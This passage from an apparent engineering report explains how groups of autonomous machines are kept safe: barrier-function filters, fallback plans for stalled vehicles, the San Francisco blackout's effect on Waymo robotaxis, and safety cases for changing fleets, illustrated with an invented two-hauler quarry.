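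Their formula would still need changing for haulers, because it makes the minimum gap too short. It adds the two robots' acceleration limits together. Suppose a loaded hauler limited to 1 metre per second squared and an empty one limited to 2 approach each other, each at 8 metres per second. Their closing speed is 16 metres per second, so the formula gives a minimum gap of 16² / (2 × 3), or about 43 metres. But they need 32 and 16 metres to brake, or 48 in total. The formula gives a smaller figure because it assumes the more agile robot can stop and then immediately back away from the other, which a small robot can do but a hauler cannot do with its brakes.

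Other researchers have since treated the split as a separate design choice. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) defines an agent's responsibility by how far it will depart from its desired command to satisfy the shared constraint. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) limits each robot's share to what it can physically do. In the quarry at a 40-metre gap, a rule that gave A 80% of the braking would require it to brake at 2.4 metres per second squared. Clipping would reduce this to A's limit of 2, and B would supply the remaining 1.

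*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) instead makes one agent in each pair enforce the whole constraint. This avoids duplicated effort, but the proof holds only if that agent never overestimates how much its neighbour will help. Haulers A and B could not use this method at a 40-metre gap if both were moving at 8 metres per second. If B were parked, *h* would be 24 metres and A would not have to brake yet.

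### Filters that a neural network has learned

A central filter has more to calculate as a group grows, because every pair of agents adds a constraint. Three robots form 3 pairs, and twenty form 190. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured a computation time of 0.3 milliseconds per step for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty. With twenty robots, the calculation uses a third of the time available for each step, not counting the time to collect every robot's data.

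Gadipudi and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to behave as though the filter were present, and then removed the filter. An ordinary learning method led to collisions in 98% of simulated runs, because the filter had corrected every dangerous command during training and the network never learned what those commands would have done. Gadipudi and colleagues instead trained their network only on the corrected commands and the filter's responses to thousands of artificial near-collisions.

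The network used only what each robot could sense nearby and had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs, 600 with one robot and 1,200 with three. If the three-robot runs are treated as alike, the 3/*n* rule puts their collision rate below about 1 in 400. When the team tested larger groups, a network trained with three robots had no collisions with up to eight, but 3.3% of runs with twenty robots in randomly arranged scenes had a collision. In 17 of 18 flights with up to five small Crazyflie drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

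Other learned systems have handled larger groups in simulation. *GCBF+* (2024) trained a barrier function with 8 agents and tested it with more than 1,000. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports safety rates of 99.5% to 99.9% with 512 agents, depending on whether they communicated. If those rates are the share of agents that stayed safe, 99.5% means that two or three of the 512 became unsafe in a typical run. That would be unacceptable in a quarry, even though it would be a good result for research software.

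Both of these teams also flew Crazyflies, and *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) reports Crazyflie flights too. But in at least three of the four projects, one computer on the ground ran the software for all the drones. Haulers from two firms would have separate computers, clocks and position sensors, and these flights hardly test what happens when those disagree.

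Gadipudi and colleagues prove that if an imperfect network misses the barrier rule by at most ν, *h* can never fall below −ν/α, because small errors do not build up over time. With α = 0.5, a shortfall of 1 metre per second could take *h* down to −2 metres, so an extra 2 metres of gap would cover it. The proof applies to robots whose commands set their speed directly. For robots whose commands set acceleration, such as haulers, the team relied on tests instead. The value of ν is also uncertain in situations that the training did not cover. Removing the filter would save a quarry with three haulers only a fraction of a millisecond, so the quarry should keep the filter.

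### Safe in pairs, unsafe in threes

In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness that affects both exact and learned filters. In their simulation, three air taxis, which cannot stop in mid-air, started from positions where any two could have avoided each other. All three tried to keep clear but still came closer than the safety distance, because a manoeuvre that satisfies one pair's constraint can break another's. Such a position is called a "leaky corner", and finding all of them without redoing the analysis for the whole group is an unsolved problem.

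The same thing can happen on the quarry's level road. Suppose a loaded hauler, C, follows 10 metres behind A when A meets B at a gap of 40 metres. C can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 32 metres to stop. If A brakes harder than about 1.45 metres per second squared, C will run into A. But the equal split with B requires A to brake at 1.5, so A's two constraints conflict.

The haulers can still avoid a collision, because B can do more than its half. If A brakes at 1.4 and B at the full 2, all three stop with about a metre to spare on either side of A. Neither A nor B would find this solution by applying the equal split. Finding it requires a calculation that covers all three haulers, or at least a signal to B that A needs it to do more than half.

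Choi and colleagues deal with the problem in layers. During training, they penalise a taxi for being near more than one other taxi, so that it learns to avoid crowds. If several do come close, the software gives priority to the neighbour with the smallest margin, and a filter then corrects the taxi's course. They prove that a taxi with only one neighbour inside the conflict range can stay safe, since it can coordinate with that neighbour while the others keep clear. However, the proof covers only that taxi's safety, and its neighbours may still come into conflict with each other.

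Their filter also has two versions. In the cooperative version, both agents solve the same problem and each carries out its own part of the solution, which works only if both run compatible software. The non-cooperative version assumes the other agent will do the worst thing it can. On the quarry's single-lane road, no gap protects A if B never brakes, so this version would have to keep A off the road until B had left it.

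### Deadlock and opposing overrides

A barrier function can prevent dangerous moves, but it does not make any agent give way. Two haulers that meet on the quarry's ramp and stop in time satisfy *h* ≥ 0 even if they never move again. Wang and colleagues observed such deadlocks and left them to future work. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* includes a drone test with a long obstacle to check for deadlocks.

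A low collision rate can mislead unless it is reported with the success rate. In one of Gadipudi and colleagues' comparisons, robots using an earlier learning method collided in only 4.7% of runs, but none reached its goal. Robots using Gadipudi and colleagues' own network reached 93 to 95% of their goals in the same crowded scenes, about as many as with the filter.

Two monitors can also give one machine conflicting commands. If one monitor moves hauler A away from loose rock and another keeps it off an occupied ramp, the quarry has the same conflict between those two duties as before. Both monitors are working correctly, but the hauler may follow whichever command was sent last, so the designer has to decide beforehand which monitor takes priority.

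A person's commands can conflict with a monitor's in the same way. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier-function monitor installed on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The monitor continually predicted whether a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would keep the aircraft within its limits. As the predicted margin shrank, the monitor blended more of the turn into the pilot's commands. Over five flights in September 2024, a pilot deliberately pushed against limits on altitude, g-force and airspace, and the monitor passed all 14 tests.

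The monitor had two visible flaws. The g-force overshot its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls were more complicated than the monitor's model of them. And when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the monitor. The team could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to. These are strong results for a monitor on a full-size machine, although the team tested only one aircraft. The team lists avoiding other aircraft as future work.

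### Old data and absent monitors

The quarry calculation ignored delay, which can use up the whole margin. Suppose A knows its own position exactly but B's last report is one second old. B has moved 8 metres closer since then, so when A calculates a gap of 40 metres and *h* = 8, the true gap is 32 metres and *h* is zero. The filter requires A to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared when both haulers should already be braking at 2. The simplest remedy is to subtract the distance B could have travelled since its report from the calculated gap.

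A reserve is also needed to cover short periods when the monitor stops working. The method of Niu and colleagues requires this reserve to be at least the fastest possible rate of margin loss multiplied by the length of the longest outage. For a one-second restart, 8 metres is enough if A holds its speed while B brakes fully, but A would need more if its driving software might make it accelerate during the outage.

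### Deciding who gives way

Designers can resolve conflicts between enforcers by priority, by reservation or by a coordinated manoeuvre. Barrier functions allow a simple form of priority, in which two agents use different values of α. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the robot with the higher value drove straight on and the other went around it. The pair remained safe whichever values they used, so a wrong priority would cause a delay but not a collision.

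Ranking neighbours by urgency, as the air-taxi software does, is less predictable. Agent A may rank B as its most urgent neighbour and count on B's help while B is busy avoiding C. An agent should therefore rely on another's help only when each has ranked the other as most urgent.

Under a reservation, site control admits one hauler at a time. This adds waiting time but prevents deadlock, because the second hauler doesn't enter until the first has left.

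Aviation combines these methods. Air traffic controllers and flight planning keep most aircraft well apart. If two still come too close, their collision avoidance (TCAS) units coordinate so that one is told to climb and the other to descend, and these instructions now take priority over a controller's. If both units choose the same direction, the one on the aircraft with the higher unique address reverses its choice. This rule is quick and gives both units the same answer, though it doesn't account for which aircraft could climb more easily.

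Choi and colleagues point out that TCAS and ACAS X rely on there being no more than two aircraft in a conflict. Earlier planning normally ensures this, but it might not in dense air-taxi traffic, where a coordinated manoeuvre designed for two aircraft could send one of them towards a third. In the quarry, barrier filters should likewise be a backup to site control's reservations. The company should also space haulers that follow one another far enough apart that A can brake fully for B without being hit by C.

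### The monitor as a source of hazards

A monitor that can override a controller is itself a controller, so it can issue unsafe commands. Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to such a monitor in a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network flies a wingman into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A monitor filters the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside its permitted airspace. A second monitor checks limits such as roll and airspeed, and gives control to an onboard safety pilot if the wingman exceeds them. The pilot can also take over at any time.

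The analysts went through the filtering monitor's possible commands in the same way as any other controller's. The table gives some of their findings.

| Unsafe action by the monitor | Possible cause | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It sends a command that brings the aircraft too close together | The lead's position report is wrong | Compare each report with earlier ones and with the aircraft's physical limits |
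| It sends a command that brings the aircraft too close together | The monitor sends speed in feet per second, and the next component expects knots | Make both use the same units and format |
| It corrects the network too late | The calculation takes longer than the time allowed, or clocks have drifted apart | Limit the calculation to part of the time slot, and synchronise the clocks |
| It sends no correction | No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
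| It sends no correction | Somebody switched it off and restarts it when the aircraft are already too close | Check the separation and warn the crew before the restart |

The last row has an equivalent in the quarry. Suppose somebody restarts A's monitor when the haulers are 30 metres apart and still driving at 8 metres per second. *h* is then −2, and the monitor cannot prevent a collision even if both haulers brake fully. Testing the monitor only from safe starting positions would not reveal this.

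The analysis also changed the design by showing that the crew needed more feedback about the monitor and the network, and that the system had to check the starting positions before each test. It also raised the concern that if the filtering monitor allows the aircraft too close to the second monitor's limits, a little sensor noise will repeatedly trigger a handover to the pilot and end the test. The analysts wanted a buffer between the two sets of limits but had not yet decided its size.

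Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early work, and they analysed a flight that had not taken place. Their results are evidence that STPA can find faults in a monitor's design, but not that the remedies work. Many of the remedies also depend on the safety pilot to take over when the monitor fails, loses its data or cannot find a safe command, and a driverless hauler has nobody on board to do that.

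## Planning for lost links, stopped vehicles and overloaded helpers

A driverless hauler needs a fallback state for when it loses its radio link or its monitor finds no safe command. A fallback state is the condition an agent moves to when it can no longer continue its task safely. Stopping is the obvious choice for a single vehicle, but in a group a stopped vehicle can itself be a danger.

Suppose hauler A in the invented quarry loses its link halfway up the ramp and stops. A is unlikely to hit anything, but it blocks hauler B from coming down for its next load. If loose rock then injures the operator at the loading face, and the ramp is the only way in, an ambulance cannot get through until somebody walks out to A and moves it.

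If only the link has failed, A would do better to keep going. It has 150 metres left, which takes 30 seconds at 5 metres per second, and it can then park beyond the top. This is safe only if site control keeps B off the ramp after A's reports stop, so A's owner cannot choose A's fallback state alone. The table lists a set of compatible fallbacks.

| What fails while A is on the ramp | What A does | What the others must do |
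|---|---|---|
| A's radio link | Drives to the top and parks beyond the ramp | Site control holds B until a person confirms that A has left |
| A's obstacle sensors | Stops and reports its position | Site control holds B, and a technician drives A off the ramp |
| The whole site's radio network | Drives to the top and parks beyond the ramp | B stays where it is without waiting for an order |

A network failure is the hardest case because it also blocks the message telling B to wait. B will stay off the ramp only if its software already requires fresh permission to enter, rather than letting it enter whenever it hasn't been told to wait.

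Little has been published on fallbacks that several vehicles agree on. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, cite Vu and colleagues for the idea of a "concerted" manoeuvre, in which several vehicles carry out their fallback together. Most of the other work they review covers a single vehicle only until it stops, and their own study of what should happen next deals with private cars. An assessor will probably have to write the rules for each site from scratch.

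### Whether a stop in a live lane qualifies

Road-vehicle standards call the end point of a fallback the minimal risk condition, and the driving that leads to it the minimal risk manoeuvre. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European taxonomy, defines the condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped on a hard shoulder clearly qualifies, but it is disputed whether a car stopped in a lane of moving traffic does.

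ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) supports a broad reading of what counts as a fallback, since it sets requirements and tests for two simple manoeuvres, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A car that can no longer steer cannot reach the shoulder, so a standard that excluded these stops would leave it with no fallback.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that some stops should not count as a minimal risk condition. He relies on SAE International's levels of driving automation. A level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 system may depend on a person to take over. If a car pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right label. To claim level 4, a company would then need cars that keep moving safely, or get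 out of the way, while they wait.

Other researchers accept the broad definition but warn against reading too much into it. Kröger and Brettin describe the condition as the least risky state available at the time, which need not be safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a similar distinction by Stolte and colleagues, under which the remaining risk may be higher than people have agreed to accept. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that less movement means less risk of an accident. That is often true of crashes, but a car parked across the doors of a fire station could cause deaths without hitting anything. Guidance from BSI, the British standards body, partly covers this because it takes into account conditions around the vehicle as well as the manoeuvre.

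For a group, the total effect of the stops matters more than the label. Kröger and Brettin cite a more useful test based on how often vehicles make the manoeuvre, how risky their stopping places are, and how quickly somebody resolves each stop. The speed of resolution depends on staff. They say the ISO standard requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes its trip, so every stop adds to staff workload.

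### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for a reply.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service, the first signals failed around noon, and the company saw no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual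 level. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

The filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the car in the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total is not a failure rate for dark signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority later wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

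The stopped cars obstructed emergency crews and public transit, according to the city's records. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the emergency services, describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m., met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo cars also obstructed crews going to two fires, one of them at the substation. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed one public transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

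The city found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. The count is probably too low, because city staff had more urgent work than recording stalled cars. The city concedes that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

### A management failure or a design failure

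Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He said the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

The city's timings partly support Koopman. Waymo dates the surge in requests to about 5 p.m., but firefighters had to move a Waymo car at the substation soon after 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers began calling the hotline around 3 p.m. The dispatchers' repeated calls were a stronger warning than one blocked street, which might not have justified withdrawing hundreds of taxis from a city where the blackout had also closed at least one train station.

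Management only partly explains what happened. Waymo's engineers also chose a design in which a car may wait in the road for an answer, which is tolerable only if answers come quickly. In safety-contract terms, prompt help was an assumption. When the outage made it false, the cars kept waiting, as they were designed to.

Smith also pointed out that, in images from that evening, some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing one car may require somebody to free another first, which is difficult when the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. He suggested that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Smith offered these explanations as speculation. Waymo's account confirms the backlog but does not give the order in which staff answered requests.

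### Three hundred cars and ten assistants

Such a backlog can form quickly. In a hypothetical fleet of 300 cars, ten remote assistants each take one minute to answer a request, so together they can handle 10 × 60 = 600 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car makes one request every two hours. That produces 150 requests an hour, a quarter of what the assistants can handle.

Then a blackout raises the rate to one request per car every six minutes. The 300 cars now make 3,000 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 2,400 an hour, or 40 a minute.

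It cannot keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car makes no new requests. If *q* cars are waiting, the other 300 − *q* each make 10 requests an hour. The backlog levels off when new requests match the staff's capacity:

10 × (300 − *q*) = 600, so *q* = 240

At that point, 60 cars are driving and 240 are stopped in the road. Each car waits 24 minutes for help, drives for about six minutes, and then needs help again.

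On these averages, half of the 240 vehicles would be waiting for help after just over four minutes, and about 220 after 15 minutes. If managers noticed the queue at once but took 15 minutes to decide what to do, they would be too late to keep most of the fleet out of it. They would have had no warning on a normal day, because the assistants could handle four times the usual demand.

To keep up during the blackout, the company would need more than 50 assistants, fewer than 60 cars in the affected area, or software changes that cut the cars' requests by more than 80%.

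The assumption of one minute per request is also optimistic. Kröger and Brettin point out that remote operators may suddenly go from having little to do to having too much, perhaps while watching several vehicles in conditions they never trained for. If each request took two minutes, the staff could answer only 300 an hour. The backlog would level off at 270 cars, each waiting 54 minutes, with 30 cars driving. The same would happen if requests took one minute but half the answers went to cars that were blocked by another car and had to ask again. Amazon's recovery from its 2025 outage stalled for a similar reason.

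When the lights come back and requests return to normal, the ten assistants need about 28 minutes to clear the 240 waiting cars. The order in which they answer makes a large difference to everyone else on the road. Suppose five of the cars are in line at one junction, and the car at the front was the last of the 240 to ask for help. It holds up the other four for 24 minutes if the assistants answer in order of arrival, but for only one minute if they answer it first.

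Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation for the real fleet. The company apologised for the disruption at a hearing of San Francisco's supervisors on 2 March 2026, but declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

### What changed in 2026

Waymo told the commission that it had installed an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they make fewer requests. At the supervisors' hearing, it described a system for deciding which operational problems to handle first. In the invented fleet, marking the region would help most because it reduces demand, while the alert would save only some of the minutes lost before a decision.

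The company and the city disagree about whether this is enough. Waymo did not think the event raised any safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its rules. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with city agencies.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They had been in preparation since 2024, so the blackout did not prompt them, but several bear on it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists the main ones:

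- From 1 July 2026, companies must answer an emergency line for first responders within 30 seconds.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area, where previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit.
- Companies must report immobilised vehicles, and must state whether several of their vehicles stopped at the same time.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a company must also direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area when emergency officials declare it off limits. This requirement and the question about simultaneous stops both concern the fleet as a whole, unlike rules for single vehicles.

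The rules would have addressed only part of the December problem. The city asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 p.m. and at 5:55 was still asking when a field team would arrive, so a faster answer on the telephone would not have freed the ambulance. The reporting rule covers only vehicles that somebody has to retrieve or drive. Over 96% of December's long stops ended with the car driving on, so the rule would not require reports of them, however long they blocked a street. The utilities commission collects figures on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims that the data in its quarterly reports are confidential.

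In August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved a larger service area for Waymo. According to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), they first asked how the company protects riders during major disruptions, and found the answer responsive. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout as an example of what could happen to its buses and trolleys, but the staff ruled that this concern was outside the scope of their review. The approval therefore shows that Waymo has procedures for disruptions, but is weak evidence that they would work.

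Later events suggest that the problem extends beyond dark traffic signals. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. Marking a blackout region would not help cars stuck in a traffic jam.

Waymo acted earlier in November than it had in December. The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, reports that the company tracked a storm, reduced its fleet in advance, and paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. That compares well with December, though a forecast storm gives more warning than a substation fire. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports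 that the DMV had barred Waymo from the state's freeways the day before the suspension, as an "imminent hazard" after other recent incidents.

### A checklist for the whole group

The blackout and the invented fleet suggest four questions to settle before a group starts work. The last column gives answers for the quarry, using invented figures.

| Check | What to work out | The quarry's answer |
|---|---|---|
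| Shared causes | Which single event could put several members into fallback at once, and would it also disable their helpers or parking places? | Losing the radio network stops both haulers from taking new trips and leaves the operator unable to move either |
| Capacity limits | How many requests, calls and retrievals can staff handle in an hour, and how many would the worst shared cause produce? | One technician needs 20 minutes per hauler, so recovering both takes 40 |
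| Order of recovery | Which stopped members block other members or an emergency route? | The technician goes first to any hauler on the ramp |
| Suspension | What triggers it, who orders it, and where does each member go? | Site control starts no new trips once either hauler's reports stop, and the shift supervisor decides when to resume |

The search for shared causes has to include the helpers. The San Francisco outage also cut power at Waymo's facilities, which is why the company had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. At the March hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the first-responder hotline. Separate staff for the hotline would keep a backlog of requests from delaying those answers.

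Suspension is the hardest of the four to time. A trigger based on the rate of requests for help gives more warning than one based on how long cars have been waiting. The invented company could stop accepting trips in an area once requests reached 300 an hour, which is twice the normal rate and half of what its staff can handle. A sudden blackout would push requests past that level within a minute. False alarms would lose the company fares and leave some passengers without a ride, so it would make sense to start with the affected area and withdraw the whole fleet only if the rate kept rising.

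Suspending a service does not clear the streets by itself. In San Francisco, incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars were still waiting for answers to earlier requests. The plan also has to give every member somewhere to go. If both haulers in the quarry are told to pull into the refuge at the bottom of the ramp, and it has room for only one, the second will stop on the ramp.

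## Arguing that the whole is safe as its members change

The company in the invented quarry now has a control structure, tables of unsafe commands, simulation results, contracts and fallback plans, and somebody has to use them to decide whether the haulers may start work. Engineers support such decisions with an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a group of systems, the argument must also still hold after changes, such as new software in one hauler or a replacement hauler from a different firm.

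### York's guidance for a single machine

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) sets out a pattern for a safety case. The top claim is that the machine is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. Two claims support it, one about operation inside the context the designers defined and the other about what happens when the machine leaves that context. Inside the context, the designers must show that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. This is weak evidence of safety if they missed many scenarios, so the pattern marks places like this where the case needs a further argument about confidence.

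*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team builds the safety case in eight phases, from defining the context to verifying the machine. After each phase, the team fills in a standard argument template with the documents it has just produced. The finished case supports a decision on whether to deploy the machine, and a regulator may examine that decision.

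The guidance covers work done before deployment and does not explicitly cover what several collaborating systems add. It also relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe", but the owners of the systems in a group have to agree on one. The operating context is harder to define because each member is part of the others' context. In the invented ramp example, if hauler A's radio fails, both haulers have left their operating contexts, although nothing is wrong with hauler B.

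### A skeleton for the quarry

The table outlines a case for the invented quarry, with one argument per hazard and a separate argument about interactions.

| Claim | Main evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** two haulers can carry rock from the loading face to the crusher with acceptable safety | All the claims below | Quarry company |
| **Hazard:** haulers never travel in opposite directions on the ramp | Tests that site control holds one hauler until the other is well clear | Quarry company |
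| **Hazard:** no hauler stays under loose rock | Timed drills of the operator's emergency order, and a clear refuge | Quarry company and hauler firms |
| **Hazard:** no hauler enters an area where people are working | Tests at the edge of each work area, including with a lost radio link | Quarry company and hauler firms |
| **Hazard:** no hauler drives off while the loader's bucket is over it | Tests that site control waits for the operator's release | Quarry company |
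| **Members:** each hauler keeps its guarantees | Braking tests, loaded and empty, and tests of sensors and positioning | Each hauler firm |
| **Interactions:** commands, guarantees and fallbacks fit together | Tables of command combinations and orders, a guarantee for every assumption, and a list of shared networks, maps and clocks | Quarry company |
| **Confidence:** the list of hazards is nearly complete | Two analysts' separate lists, and near-miss records | Independent assessor |

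Evidence about individual members cannot support the claim about their interactions. Under the invented 40-metre braking contract, each hauler would have passed its own tests, and an assessor would find the false braking assumption only by comparing the contracts. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) likewise includes both the modules and the interfaces between them in the case.

### Conditional certificates, step by step

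The evidence about a hauler can go out of date on the day its owner changes the software. Repeating the whole case each time could keep the quarry idle for weeks, but without a new check the company would be relying on tests of a machine that has since changed. Trapp (2015), in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, describes a compromise called conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. Experts do nearly all the analysis beforehand, and the machines complete it when they meet:

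1. The maker writes several alternative guarantees for a member, best first. Each has a condition, which can combine demands on other members with "runtime evidence", meaning checks during operation such as a sensor's self-test. A default guarantee has no condition and may promise nothing.
2. Safety experts check the argument behind every alternative and issue the certificate in a form that software can evaluate.
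3. When members connect, the evaluation starts with those that need nothing from the others. Each offers the best guarantee whose condition is true to the members that depend on it.
4. The member at the top works out its own guarantee in the same way, compares it with what the joint task requires, and accepts or rejects the combination.
5. The members repeat the evaluation whenever the group changes. They can also monitor the runtime evidence and respond when a condition fails.

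Trapp's example is a baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. Before it can offer any safety guarantee, the baler must pass a self-check and confirm that both machines follow the ISOBUS standard for farm machinery and can work together. One of its guarantees is that it will not make a stationary tractor start moving. If the conditions fail, the baler falls back to its default, which offers no safety guarantee, and the pair must not work where safety depends on the baler's commands.

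The level road in the invented quarry shows how a failed condition can slow a group down. Two haulers that meet there at 8 metres per second, one loaded and one empty, need 56 metres to stop. They have that distance only if each detects the other from at least 56 metres away. Suppose each hauler's certificate offers these guarantees:

| Hauler's guarantee | Condition | Speed limit set by site control |
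|---|---|---|
| Detects another hauler at 60 metres | The sensor passes its self-test and the dust reading is low | 8 metres per second |
| Detects another hauler at 25 metres | The sensor passes its self-test | 5 metres per second |
| None (default) | None | Road closed |

In the afternoon the wind picks up and the dust reading on hauler A rises. A can now guarantee a range of only 25 metres. B still guarantees 60, but both must brake in time, so site control uses the shorter range and lowers the speed limit for both. At 5 metres per second, each hauler travels 2.5 metres before it brakes. The loaded one then needs 12.5 metres to stop and the empty one 6.25. The total is 23.75 metres, which is within the 25.

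Without the certificates, the company would always have to assume dust and keep to the lower speed limit. On a 400-metre road, that would lengthen every trip from 50 seconds to 80.

Changing speed creates a separate danger. Suppose A's message takes up to 1 second to produce a new limit. The haulers take another 0.5 seconds to react, and the loaded one needs 3 seconds to slow from 8 to 5 metres per second. For those 4.5 seconds, the haulers may be too fast for a 25-metre range. The dust threshold therefore has to be low enough that A can still detect B at 56 metres for at least 4.5 seconds after the reading crosses it. An assessor who checked the two speed limits separately would find both safe and miss the danger during the change.

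Trapp points out that such certificates cover only "known unknowns", conditions that somebody anticipated without knowing when they would occur. If fog shortened A's sensor range without affecting the dust reading, A would still guarantee 60 metres. The members also need a shared list of services and failure types, because one machine's demand must match another's guarantee exactly. The original ramp conflict would have gone unnoticed if nobody had included "hold the other hauler" in that list.

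### Monitoring agents that carry safety models

In *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, Kabir and Papadopoulos argue that nobody can foresee every configuration of an open group, such as connected cars on public roads, and that there is no single authority from which to derive requirements for the whole. They propose giving each system a monitoring agent that carries models of how that system can fail. These models may be fault trees, conditional certificates or Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of an event from the evidence so far. The agents exchange states, guarantees and demands, then work out together whether the group is safe and what each member should do.

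The demonstration is a production cell in which three robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot can do any of the three jobs until a tool breaks, but has time for only one. The model has three possible outputs: the present arrangement works, the robots must swap jobs, or the cell must stop. In one test, robots 1 and 3 could only tighten. No swap could help, so the correct output was that the cell must stop. The model's output was correct in all six hypothetical tests that the paper reports.

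This is a much easier problem than the one the paper starts from. With three tools, each robot has eight possible states, so the cell has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, and the jobs can be shared out in six ways. A program could check all 3,072 cases beforehand. The cell also has a central authority, because it has a model of the whole and a controller that assigns the jobs. "Safe" here means that the cell can finish a workpiece in the right order, which is a production goal. The tests show that the members' models can be combined, but they do not cover unforeseen configurations or the prevention of harm.

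The agents are also meant to check their own models against events and report when a model no longer fits, so that people can suspend certification. That would be useful in the quarry when fog appears. Kabir and Papadopoulos are also exploring machine learning to repair the models during operation. A repaired model would need the same checks as the original before anyone relied on it, which would remove much of the gain in speed.

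### Updating the argument at a quarry

The SUCCESS project, on the safety of semi-automated quarries, tried to keep the written safety argument up to date. According to its final report for a University of York funding programme, the project team wrote safety contracts for sources of uncertainty and attached them to the argument. Software compared the contracts with site data, tracked deviations, and updated both the contracts and the argument. In the demonstration, the data came from Volvo training simulators that the team had adapted to act as digital twins (working models of the real machines), not from a working quarry.

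The software matched contracts by the names and values of their parameters but edited the argument's wording by matching text. The edited argument could therefore read correctly even though its conclusion no longer followed. Suppose the invented company's case says that haulers brake at 2 metres per second squared and therefore need a 40-metre gap, but data then show that loaded haulers brake at only 1 metre per second squared. A tool that replaced the 2 with a 1 would leave the 40-metre gap unchanged unless somebody had recorded how it was calculated. It would make sense for software to report such deviations and for an engineer to approve each change to the reasoning.

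Continuous updating may also be hard to sustain for large systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns of too much evidence from live operation, the computational difficulty of revising arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards and tools.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

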